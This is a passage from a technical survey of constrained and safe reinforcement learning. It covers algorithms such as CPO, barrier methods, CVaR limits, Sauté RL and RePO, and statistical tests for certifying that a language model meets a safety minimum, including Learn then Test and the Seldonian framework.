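Efroni and colleagues study a learner that does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Their first algorithm keeps a set of all the models consistent with the data so far. In each episode it picks the most favourable model in the set, uses a linear programme to find the best policy for that model, and runs that policy. The policy may be infeasible, but running it produces data that help rule out the model that made it look feasible.

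For this algorithm and a variant that needs less computation, both regret and violation grow at most in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes. This holds even when good episodes are not allowed to offset bad ones. Halving the bound on average violation therefore takes about four times as many episodes. The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and at least one policy that meets the required minimums.

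Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that adjust multipliers. These algorithms are easier to run, because each episode requires only ordinary planning with a single reward, but the researchers could prove √K bounds only for the signed sums. They left open whether a multiplier method could do better. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the weaker guarantee to oscillation, which keeps the individual policies from being even approximately feasible.

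Müller and colleagues answered the question by damping the oscillation with two terms added to the Lagrangian, both multiplied by a small number τ. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other, λ²/2, pulls the multiplier towards zero. In the example where the share p of questions going to A circles its solution, these terms make it spiral inward.

The spiral settles slightly below the safety minimum of 90, with a shortfall equal to τλ. With τ = 0.3, the algorithm ends at about 36% A and a safety score of 89.6. A smaller τ brings the score closer to 90 but weakens the damping, so τ has to shrink as the planned number of episodes grows.

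With the right settings, total regret and total violation over K episodes both stay below a constant times K^0.93 with high probability, even when better episodes aren't allowed to offset worse ones. The theorem assumes finite states and actions and some policy that exceeds every minimum by a margin. It implies that the share of episodes with a violation larger than any fixed size approaches zero as K grows. If the developer trains with slightly higher minimums than she needs, the share of episodes that fall below the minimums she needs also approaches zero.

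K^0.93 grows only slightly more slowly than K, so on this bound, halving the average violation could take about 20,000 times as many episodes. The paper suggests that the bound is too pessimistic, and tests the algorithm on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary multiplier method kept breaking the constraint throughout the test, and changing its learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The damped method settled near the best feasible policy, but with settings chosen by experiment, because the theorem's settings needed many episodes to show any benefit.

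Neither result guarantees that every episode is feasible. Müller and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee this without further assumptions, because a learner that knows nothing about an action cannot tell whether it is unsafe before trying it.

### Checking each update before making it

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to control constraint violations at every update, even when the policy is a neural network. Their method, CPO, has to predict how a new policy will perform on the constrained objectives using only data from the current policy.

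The prediction relies on the cost advantage, A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, rather than following the current policy from the start. The difference in total cost between a new policy and the current one is exactly the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ. But this average is over the states the new policy visits, which nobody has observed yet.

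CPO uses the states that the current policy π_k visits instead. With a ceiling c on the cost, the new policy π must satisfy the surrogate constraint

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ c, with s drawn from the states π_k visits and a from π.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the left-hand side of the surrogate constraint has the same value and slope as the true cost at π = π_k. The approximation becomes less reliable as π moves away from π_k. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from π_k is at most κ. Among the policies in that region that satisfy the surrogate constraint, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

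Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's true cost is then at most

c + √(2κ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, across states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. For an assistant that answers one question at a time, γ is 0 and the bound allows no violation, because the same questions arrive whatever the policy does. With long sequences of actions, the bound can be useless. At γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the ceiling by 140, even though the total cost cannot exceed 100 if no single step can cost more than 1.

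A stricter version of the update keeps every policy feasible in theory, if the first one is. It adds a safety allowance to the predicted cost, and this allowance grows with the new policy's distance from π_k. When γ is close to 1, the allowance is so large that the policy may hardly move, so the update uses the trust region instead, which allows larger steps but may violate the constraint.

Even the weaker bound does not hold for practical versions, because it assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. *TRC* (2023) describes how CPO is solved in practice, with linear approximations to the reward and the cost and a quadratic approximation to the divergence. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, currently 0.9, and its cost θ² must not exceed 1. A straight line through the current cost of 0.81, with slope 1.8, predicts that θ can rise to about 1.006, but the true cost there is 1.011,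 just over the ceiling. Estimating the cost and its slope from a sample adds further error.

Later methods include a repair step for such cases, but it takes effect after a policy has broken a constraint. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also uses straight-line approximations, and when a policy breaks a constraint, the next update ignores the objectives and aims only to satisfy the constraints. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) similarly switches to reducing a cost that exceeds its limit until the cost is back within that limit.

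Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO enforced its constraints on simulated walking robots. Two years later, Achiam and other researchers introduced Safety Gym, the robot tasks mentioned in the previous section. CPO's approximation errors kept it from fully meeting the cost limit in nearly all of these environments. Multiplier methods stayed closer to the limit, even though they have no guarantees for individual updates. The researchers suspected that the new tasks were harder than those in the original experiments.

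### Keeping a margin throughout

Barrier methods start inside the feasible region and make it increasingly costly to approach the edge. For a policy that exceeds every minimum, the algorithm maximises

J0(π) + b × the sum of log(Ji(π) − di) over all secondary objectives.

The margin is Ji(π) − di, and b is a small positive number. As any margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the best policy keeps every margin above zero.

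For mixtures of A and B, the best margin is 0.75b. With b = 1, the algorithm settles at a safety score of 90.75 and a helpfulness score of 75.7, one point below that of the best feasible mixture. With b = 0.1, the loss is a tenth of a point. The barrier in effect puts a weight on safety equal to b divided by the margin. This weight rises as the policy approaches a violation, whereas a multiplier rises only after one. With b = 1, the weight is 0.2 when the margin is 5 and 10 when the margin is 0.1. At the solution it is 4/3, the same as the best multiplier.

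*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training from human judgements. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, shows people answers from the original and altered policies, and uses their preferences to work out which direction improves helpfulness and which improves safety. People may read answers from altered policies that never become the main one, so the researchers require the altered policies to be feasible too.

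The algorithm estimates each margin by asking people whether individual answers are acceptable. It then uses a lower confidence bound, which is unlikely to exceed the true margin. It limits the size of each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half, so a single update cannot take a level below its minimum.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs stays feasible. The proof requires a known starting policy that clears every minimum, limits on how sharply behaviour can change with the parameters, and that whenever some margins are narrow, a single change to the parameters can widen all of them at once. Under these conditions, no main policy's margin falls below a constant times b. The constant shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, and is at best 1/12 for one constraint and less than 1/100,000 for three.

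The guarantee requires a great deal of data. To get within roughly ε of the best feasible policy, the algorithm needs on the order of

ε⁻⁶ + n³ε⁻⁵ sampled trajectories and ε⁻⁸ + n⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgements,

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of parameters it trains. Halving ε multiplies the first terms by 64 and 256. The paper emphasises that these terms don't depend on n, but the others are larger unless ε is tiny. With n = 8, and ignoring constants, n⁵ε⁻⁷ is the larger term for judgements until ε falls below about 1/33,000.

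The experiments compare the barrier method with the multiplier method of Liu, Kline and Wei. In a small artificial problem with six states and three constraints, between 67% and 69% of the multiplier method's policies were infeasible, depending on how noisy the judgements were. The barrier method had no infeasible policies, but its final reward was further from the best possible.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters, but adjusted only eight added parameters.

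| | Barrier method | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible policies during training | None | 43.5% |
| Smallest estimated margin | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start for the barrier method) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

This experiment simulated all its judgements from the scores of a reward model and a cost model. With 1,024 trajectories, 512 comparison pairs and 256 simulated judges for each, 300 rounds add up to about 157 million judgements per run, more than any developer could collect from people.

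The multiplier method's feasible policies had an average helpfulness of 2.86, higher than the barrier method's final score. A developer who trains offline could therefore run the multiplier method, discard the infeasible policies and release one of the others after testing it on fresh data. The barrier method's lower helpfulness is justified only if somebody would be exposed to the policies the developer discards.

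### Zero violation with a known safe policy

A learner that already has a safe policy can fall back on it whenever a new one looks doubtful. Efroni and colleagues describe earlier methods that ran a trusted baseline until they had built up enough margin to allow some exploration, but judge these methods too conservative to work well in practice.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe policy more sparingly, for problems with several objectives to maximise as well as constraints to meet. The user gives each objective a weight, and the algorithm looks for a feasible policy that keeps the largest weighted shortfall small. The shortfall on an objective is the gap between the policy's value and the best value any feasible policy could reach on that objective.

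In each episode the algorithm picks a candidate policy using favourable estimates of the rewards. It then computes the highest cost the candidate could have, given the data so far, and runs the safe policy just often enough to bring the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the developer knows that 1% of answers from the safe policy, C, are unsafe, her ceiling is 10%, and the candidate's rate could be as high as 16%. The algorithm runs C with probability 0.4 and the candidate with probability 0.6, since 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 16% = 10%.

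With high probability, the algorithm never runs a policy that violates a constraint, but "policy" here includes the random choice between C and the candidate. The algorithm makes that choice once, at the start of the episode, so if it picks the candidate, up to 16% of the answers in that episode may be unsafe. A patient whose treatment is one episode could therefore be treated under a candidate policy that breaks the limit, even though the guarantee holds.

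For problems with finitely many states and actions, the final policy's distance from the best feasible one after T episodes is at most proportional to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. One term in the bound is inversely proportional to the square of the safe policy's margin below the ceiling. That margin is 9 percentage points for C and 5 for B, so the term is about 3.2 times as large if the developer uses B as the safe policy.

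The basic algorithm needs to know both a safe policy and its costs. If the learner knows only the policy, it can run that policy alone until it has estimated the costs well enough, without any violation. If it knows neither, it must first search for a safe policy by trying some that may be unsafe. Li, Shu and colleagues show that in this case all the violations occur during the search, and their total stays bounded however long the learner continues afterwards. The bound on the length of the search roughly quadruples when the margin by which the safest available policy meets the limits is halved.

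## What a minimum on the average leaves unprotected

A policy can meet its minimum level throughout training and still treat some people badly. The assistant described earlier, for example, has S = 90 although it gives unsafe answers to every question about medicines, which make up a tenth of all questions. An average can also hide a single answer with a very high cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 each and one has a cost of +90, the average cost is −0.09, which meets a ceiling of zero.

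Optimisation can select such policies. Suppose an unsafe answer is 30 points more helpful than a safe one on medicines, where it states a dose instead of sending the user to a pharmacist, and 5 points more helpful on other subjects. S ≥ 90 permits one unsafe answer in ten and counts them all equally, so the best policy gives all its unsafe answers on medicines. This adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 points to average helpfulness. Giving one unsafe answer in ten on every subject would add only 0.75.

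### Stricter requirements

Let Z be the cost of one answer, or the total cost of one run for a system that acts step by step, and let c be the ceiling. The developer can choose among these requirements:

- **Average:** E[Z] ≤ c.
- **Group:** E[Z] ≤ c within every group of prompts. The smallest possible group is a single prompt.
- **Chance constraint:** P(Z > c) ≤ q, for some small probability q.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average of the worst cases is at most c. At confidence level α = 0.95, the worst cases are the costliest 5%.
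- **Almost sure:** Z ≤ c with probability 1, so the limit holds in every run.
- **State-wise:** the cost of each single step stays within a limit w, in every state the system visits.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this formula for the average of the worst cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) ].

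The best ν is the cost at which the worst cases begin. Of the 100 answers above, the worst five are one with a cost of 90 and four with a cost of −1, so their average cost is 86/5 = 17.2. The formula gives the same result at ν = −1, since −1 + (0.01 × 91)/0.05 = 17.2. (Some papers give the size of the tail instead of α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses ε = 0.05, which corresponds to α = 0.95 here.)

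| Requirement, with a ceiling of 0 | Value for the 100 answers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.09 | Yes |
| At most 5% of answers cost more than 0 | 1% | Yes |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 0 | 17.2 | No |
| Every answer costs at most 0 | Highest cost is 90 | No |

The worst answer could cost up to 99 without breaking the average limit, but only up to 4 without breaking the CVaR limit.

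With the same ceiling c, an almost-sure limit implies the average, group, chance and CVaR limits. A CVaR limit implies the average limit, because the average over the worst cases is at least as high as the overall average. It also implies a chance constraint with q = 1 − α. For example, when α = 0.95, if more than 5% of answers exceed c, the average of the worst 5% exceeds c too. A group limit implies the average limit, because the overall average is a weighted average of the group averages.

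A policy can satisfy a chance constraint and still break the average limit. If the worst answer had a cost of 900 instead of 90, still only 1% of answers would exceed the ceiling, but the average would be about 8. Group and CVaR limits do not imply each other either. Every group can meet its average limit while containing a rare answer with a cost high enough to break the CVaR limit, because the group's other answers offset it. Conversely, suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a certain drug and always gets an answer with a cost of 10, while all other answers have a cost of −1. The worst 5% of answers then average −0.78, so the CVaR limit holds even though the limit for questions about that drug is broken.

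A state-wise limit of w keeps the total over T steps at or below Tw, so it implies an almost-sure limit of c on the total only if c is at least Tw.

For a single answer that is either safe or unsafe, S ≥ 90 is already a chance constraint with q = 10%. The average and chance forms differ once Z covers several answers. The best mixture of versions A and B has S = 90 whether the developer draws a version for each question or once for each user. Suppose she also requires that at most 10% of users who ask 30 questions receive more than five unsafe answers. About 7% of these users do if she draws for each question, compared with about 19% if she draws once per user, nearly all of them users who drew A. The chance constraint therefore rules out drawing once per user, which is the less fair method.

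### Which requirements keep the linear programme

Group limits add one linear condition per group, provided the state records the prompt's group. Li, Shu and colleagues show that a limit on the expected cost at one chosen time step is also linear in the occupancies. They call this stepwise safety, but it is still an average over runs. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at the fifth step in one run out of ten, and no cost otherwise, meets a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost at that step.

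A chance constraint on a total requires adding the running total to the state, because the current situation alone does not determine it. The probability of finishing above c is then a sum of occupancies, so the problem is again a linear programme. If a user asks 30 questions, the number of unsafe answers can be anything from 0 to 30, which makes the programme about 31 times as large.

Almost-sure and state-wise limits set some occupancies to zero. This leaves an ordinary decision process with no constraints, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

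CVaR is different because a mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable. Suppose the average cost of the worst 10% of runs must not exceed 2. A policy that always costs 2 meets this limit, and so does one that costs 0 in 98% of runs and 10 in the rest. If the designer picks between them with equal probability for each run, the worst 10% consists of 1% of runs at 10 and 9% at 2, which average 2.8. The set of acceptable occupancies is therefore not convex, and the proof that the duality gap is zero no longer applies, because it relied on averaging occupancies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists risk-sensitive learning among the problems that can be non-linear in the occupancies. The designer can still use linear programming if she fixes ν, which makes the CVaR formula linear. She can then keep the running total cost in the state,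 solve one linear programme for each candidate ν, and keep the best result.

### Training with a limit on the worst cases

For problems too large for linear programmes, Chow and colleagues use a multiplier method with one extra unknown, ν. The algorithm simulates many runs, moves ν towards the point where the worst cases begin, changes the policy to lower its average cost plus λ times the CVaR, and raises λ while the CVaR is above its limit. It updates ν fastest and λ slowest. The researchers prove that the method converges, but only to a policy that is best among similar ones.

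In the test, a buyer had up to 20 steps to accept a fluctuating price or wait. The limit on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes was 3.

| Method | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Updates after whole runs, no risk limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| The same with a CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Updates at every step, no risk limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| The same with a CVaR limit | 1.34 | 2.21 |
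| The same with a chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

The first CVaR-limited policy raised the average cost by 70% while giving far more protection than the limit required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm stopping at a local optimum. The chance constraint lowered the 95th-percentile cost from 3.2 to 2.3, as intended, but the worst 5% of runs had higher costs than they did with no limit. This can happen because a chance constraint limits how often bad outcomes occur but leaves their size unrestricted.

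The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers used 500,000 sample runs for this small problem and a million for a second one, about choosing advertisements.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for a limit that holds in every run. They treat the ceiling d as a budget and add the part not yet spent to the state. If l is the cost of a step and γ_l the discount factor for costs, the scaled remaining budget z starts at d and changes by

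new z = (z − l)/γ_l.

Costs are never negative, so a run that overspends stays overspent. The total is therefore within the ceiling exactly when the remaining budget z never falls below zero. The method replaces the task's ordinary cost with an infinite one whenever z is negative, and any standard learning algorithm can then minimise the new cost. A robot can take a short cut past a hazard when most of its budget is left, but will learn to go round from the same place when little is left.

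An infinite penalty would make training impossible, so the researchers use a large number n instead. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the exact problem as n grows. In their tests, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that broke the limit, but values of 10,000 and above produced new violations, which they attribute to numerical problems.

One of their experiments, balancing a double pendulum when safety and task performance conflict, shows the same pattern as the medicine example. A multiplier method and CPO both met the limit on average, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL stayed within the limit and performed best overall. When the researchers removed the remaining budget from the state, the policy became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. On a harder Safety Gym task,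 a few Sauté RL runs still broke the limit, and its average performance was lower than that of the two methods that constrain the average.

Each constraint adds a dimension to the state, which can slow learning. The limit also applies only to the finished policy, because the algorithm learns which actions exceed it by taking them.

### Forbidding actions state by state

When the designer knows what each action can lead to, she can enforce a state-wise limit before any optimisation. She deletes every action whose immediate cost is above the limit, then every action that might lead to a state with no permitted actions left, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. The second kind of deletion matters most in practice. For example, driving at 100 km/h on a straight road breaks no rule, but it may leave the driver with no permitted action at the next bend.

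Any policy that uses only the remaining actions is safe, whatever its objective. But the designer must list everything that could follow each action, and an event with a probability of one in a billion rules out an action just as a likely one does. If this removes every action in a possible starting state, no policy meets the limit.

### Penalising each unsafe answer

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a language model's answers, so safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. With two prompts, an answer with a cost of −10 offsets an unsafe one with a cost of 5, giving an average of −2.5.

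Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost Z with max(Z, 0), so a very safe answer counts the same as one exactly at the ceiling of zero. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if every answer meets the ceiling. The 100 answers at the start of this section have an average cost of −0.09, so the ordinary multiplier would fall. Their rectified average is 0.9, so RePO would raise its penalty.

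In each round, RePO sorts a batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times the cost. The weight λ then increases by an amount proportional to the average rectified cost, and never falls. Unlike a usual multiplier, λ may have no finite value at which the penalty is strong enough, because rectified costs cannot average less than zero, so no policy can satisfy the requirement with a margin and Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues cap λ to keep training stable. With the cap, the helpfulness of an answer slightly above the ceiling can still outweigh its penalty.

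Two open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, were trained. A cost model scored their answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4 judged their answers to a different set of mostly hostile prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Answers that meet the ceiling | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
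| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama 3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of low-cost answers offsetting high-cost ones. Its average cost is far below the ceiling, yet 23% of its answers exceed it. RePO cuts that share to 8.5%, a large improvement but still well short of keeping every answer under the ceiling. Average helpfulness scores rose slightly under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF.

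Peng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of rectification alone, but for Llama they also used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO, which may explain some of the gain. The same cost model supplied the training signal and the scores in the middle columns, so GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence. The prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation concerned physical dangers, hate speech, controversial subjects and malicious requests, so the results cannot show whether a model has also started to refuse harmless questions.

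### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's costs with those of a reference model at every rank: the lowest with the lowest, the median with the median, and the highest with the highest. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, it does at least as well as the reference by every measure that puts non-negative weights on the ranks. These measures include the average, which weights all ranks equally, and CVaR, which weights only the highest-cost ranks. The researchers report less harmful answers than with Safe RLHF and competitive helpfulness, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data.

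Training uses a looser condition, however. It adds up the improvements over all ranks, ignores any rank at which the new model is worse, and requires the total to reach a set level. Suppose the reference model scores 0 on every answer, where lower is better, and the new model produces the 99 answers at −1 and the one at 90. The new model is better by 1 at 99% of ranks, for a total of 0.99, and the top rank, where it is worse by 90, is ignored. This model would pass if the required total were 0.9. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high total does not certify an improvement at every rank. Putting all the weight on the top 1% of ranks would catch this failure, because the total would then be zero.

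Other recent work puts the tail in the objective instead of the constraint. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises the average reward of the worst responses, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses CVaR to account for the worst outputs of diffusion models, which generate images and other data. This approach improves the worst cases as far as possible but does not set a minimum level for them.

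### The case for averages

About 900 randomly chosen answers are enough to estimate the average S to within two percentage points when it is near 90. Equal precision for each of 100 subjects takes 90,000 answers, and so does collecting 900 answers from the worst 1%. Plain sampling throws away every answer outside the tail, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies as a central difficulty of CVaR methods. The paper samples more low-scoring answers instead. No amount of testing can establish an almost-sure limit. If 3,000 sampled answers are all safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are unsafe.

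Strict limits can also be impossible to meet. Even version C, with S = 99, has only a 74% chance of answering 30 questions safely, so a rule that no user may ever receive an unsafe answer excludes all four versions and every mixture of them. Language models in general give every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so no amount of training reduces the chance of a harmful answer to zero unless the developer also restricts which tokens the model may produce. Sootla and colleagues concede that their criterion can be too restrictive for some applications.

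A limit on every answer also makes measurement errors more harmful. One cost model trained by Peng and colleagues correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. If a cost model wrongly scores a good answer to a harmless question just above zero, the average barely changes, but a limit on each answer rules that answer out. The easiest way to satisfy the stricter limit is to refuse any question that resembles a dangerous one.

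These objections are much weaker against limits on a few groups, which still apply to averages. In the medicine example, requiring S ≥ 90 for medicine questions as well as overall lowers helpfulness by 2.25 points, and the developer can check this limit by sampling another 900 answers to medicine questions. But she has to name the group in advance. Among medicine questions, the best policy will again give its unsafe answers where they add the most helpfulness, perhaps all about one drug.

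## Guarantees from limited data: testing a policy before accepting it

The comparisons so far have mostly treated S as known, but the developer can only estimate it from answers that evaluators have checked. Suppose she keeps 1,000 questions out of training, and evaluators judge 92% of a new assistant's answers to them safe. Its true safety rate could still be below the 90% minimum. She needs a safety test, a rule for accepting or rejecting an assistant, that accepts an assistant below the minimum with probability at most δ, which she sets at 0.05.

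Hoeffding's inequality provides such a test. It limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is no lower than

observed average − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 answers and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The developer accepts the assistant only if its observed score minus 3.9 is at least 90. An observed score of 92 gives 88.1 and fails, while 95 gives 91.1 and passes.

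The test can also use a p-value, here an upper limit on the chance of a result at least this good if the true rate of unsafe answers were at the ceiling. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the formula exp(−2n(c − q)²) when q is below c, where n is the number of test answers, c is the ceiling and q is the observed rate of unsafe answers. With 1,000 test answers and a ceiling of 10%, the p-value is 0.45 for an observed rate of 8% and 0.007 for 5%. The developer accepts the policy if the p-value is at most δ.

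Extra confidence requires much less data than extra precision. With the same number of answers, lowering δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the margin only from 3.9 points to 5.1, but reducing the margin to one point at δ = 5% takes about 15,000 answers.

The margin also affects which policy the developer should train. The best mixture of A and B has a helpfulness of 76.7, but its S is exactly 90, so a valid test will reject it at least 19 times out of 20. To pass about half the time with 1,000 test answers, she needs a mixture with S ≈ 93.9, which lowers helpfulness to 71.5. With 15,000 test answers, she could aim for S = 91 and a helpfulness of 75.3, nearly four points higher than with 1,000.

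Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded score, but it is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no judgements. If the true rate of unsafe answers were 10%, the chance of seeing 80 or fewer in 1,000 answers would be about 2%. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates this probability exactly, so it accepts the observed 92% rate of safe answers, which Hoeffding's inequality rejects. Both tests are valid, but the developer must choose one before seeing the results.

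In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. When harmful answers are rare, a sample may contain none, and the lower bound is then zero. They therefore search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The probability of harm, as judged by their classifier, is at least this sum. The sum can be used to prove that a model exceeds a limit on the probability of harm, but not that it stays within the limit.

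### Choosing among several candidates

A test with δ = 0.05 can wrongly accept one infeasible assistant in 20. If the developer tests four infeasible assistants separately, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With 20 infeasible assistants, the chance can reach 64%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this formula for independent tests and notes that the probability approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

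The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With four candidates, each test uses δ = 0.0125, and the Hoeffding margin rises from 3.9 points to 4.7. The probability that at least one infeasible candidate passes is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of passing, so it cannot exceed 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general method for adjusting a trained model. The developer lists possible settings, such as different thresholds for a filter that blocks risky answers. For each setting, she computes a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the ceiling c. A multiple-testing procedure then returns a set of accepted settings, which may be empty. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in that set has a risk of at most c. She can choose any of them, even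 using the same data to find the most helpful, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

The Bonferroni margin grows with the number of settings, and for 100 settings and 1,000 answers it is 6.2 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues often avoid this increase with fixed-sequence testing. The developer chooses an order in advance, tests each candidate in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. She can accept an infeasible candidate only if the first infeasible one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

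Suppose the developer expects C to be the safest assistant, followed by B, D and A, and tests them in that order. C scores 98.5 and passes. B scores 94.3 and also passes, because 94.3 − 3.9 = 90.4. D scores 90.5 and fails, so she stops and releases B. Under Bonferroni, B would have failed at 94.3 − 4.7 = 89.6, leaving only C, which is 30 points less helpful than B. The order matters, because if she had started with D, she would have stopped at once with nothing to release.

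No correction is needed when one fixed candidate must pass several tests. Suppose an assistant must have S ≥ 90 both overall and on medicine questions. If it falls below the medicine minimum, it passes the medicine test with probability at most δ. Requiring it to pass the overall test as well cannot make acceptance more likely. With several candidates and several minimums, the developer therefore divides δ by the number of candidates but not by the number of minimums.

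*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule to choose a policy for a robot that must work with unfamiliar teammates. It divides each constraint's δ by the number of candidate policies, keeps the candidates that pass every test, and picks the one with the highest estimated return. The shares of δ don't have to be equal. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies settings for text generation, only limits their sum.

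A developer who retrains a rejected assistant and tests it again is also choosing among candidates, even though she considers them one at a time. If she makes ten attempts with fresh questions, each at δ = 0.05, the probability of at least one false acceptance can be up to 40%. If she reuses the same questions, she may also adapt the assistant to them, which would make even a single test invalid.

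### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make such a test part of the learning algorithm itself. They call their framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and the designer must produce an algorithm a that satisfies

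Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. For the assistants, g is 90 − S. The framework allows several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The designer looks for the algorithm that does best on the primary objective among those that satisfy all the constraints.

The usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to select one candidate that should do well on the primary objective and is likely to pass the test.
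3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

Because the data are split, the algorithm needs to test only one candidate, however many policies it considered in the second step. If it used the same data for selection and testing, it would favour policies that happened to look safe on those data, and the test would repeat the error.

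The probability in the formula comes only from the data. If 1,000 developers ran the algorithm on separate datasets, we would expect at most 1,000δ to receive an infeasible policy. This does not mean that a returned policy is feasible with probability 1 − δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and every candidate in those 1,000 runs has a true S of 89.9. Up to about 50 candidates pass by chance, so the guarantee holds even though every returned policy is infeasible.

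The framework counts "no solution found" as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that always returns it satisfies the constraint for any δ. Experiments must therefore report how often an algorithm finds a solution and how good that solution is, as well as how often it breaks the constraint.

Thomas and colleagues argue that their framework moves work from users to designers. A doctor can recognise a dangerous drop in blood sugar without knowing which policies cause one or how large a penalty would prevent it. She defines g and δ, and the designer's algorithm does the statistics. But the framework protects her only from behaviour she has defined. Thomas and colleagues state that it doesn't give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered.

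An algorithm is called quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions. Such assumptions often come from Student's t-test, a standard way to bound an average. The test is exact if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is usually only approximately true.

### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

The researchers tested the framework on records from 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university. They defined the undesirable behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for men and women. This definition allows higher predictions for one group if that group's actual grades are higher.

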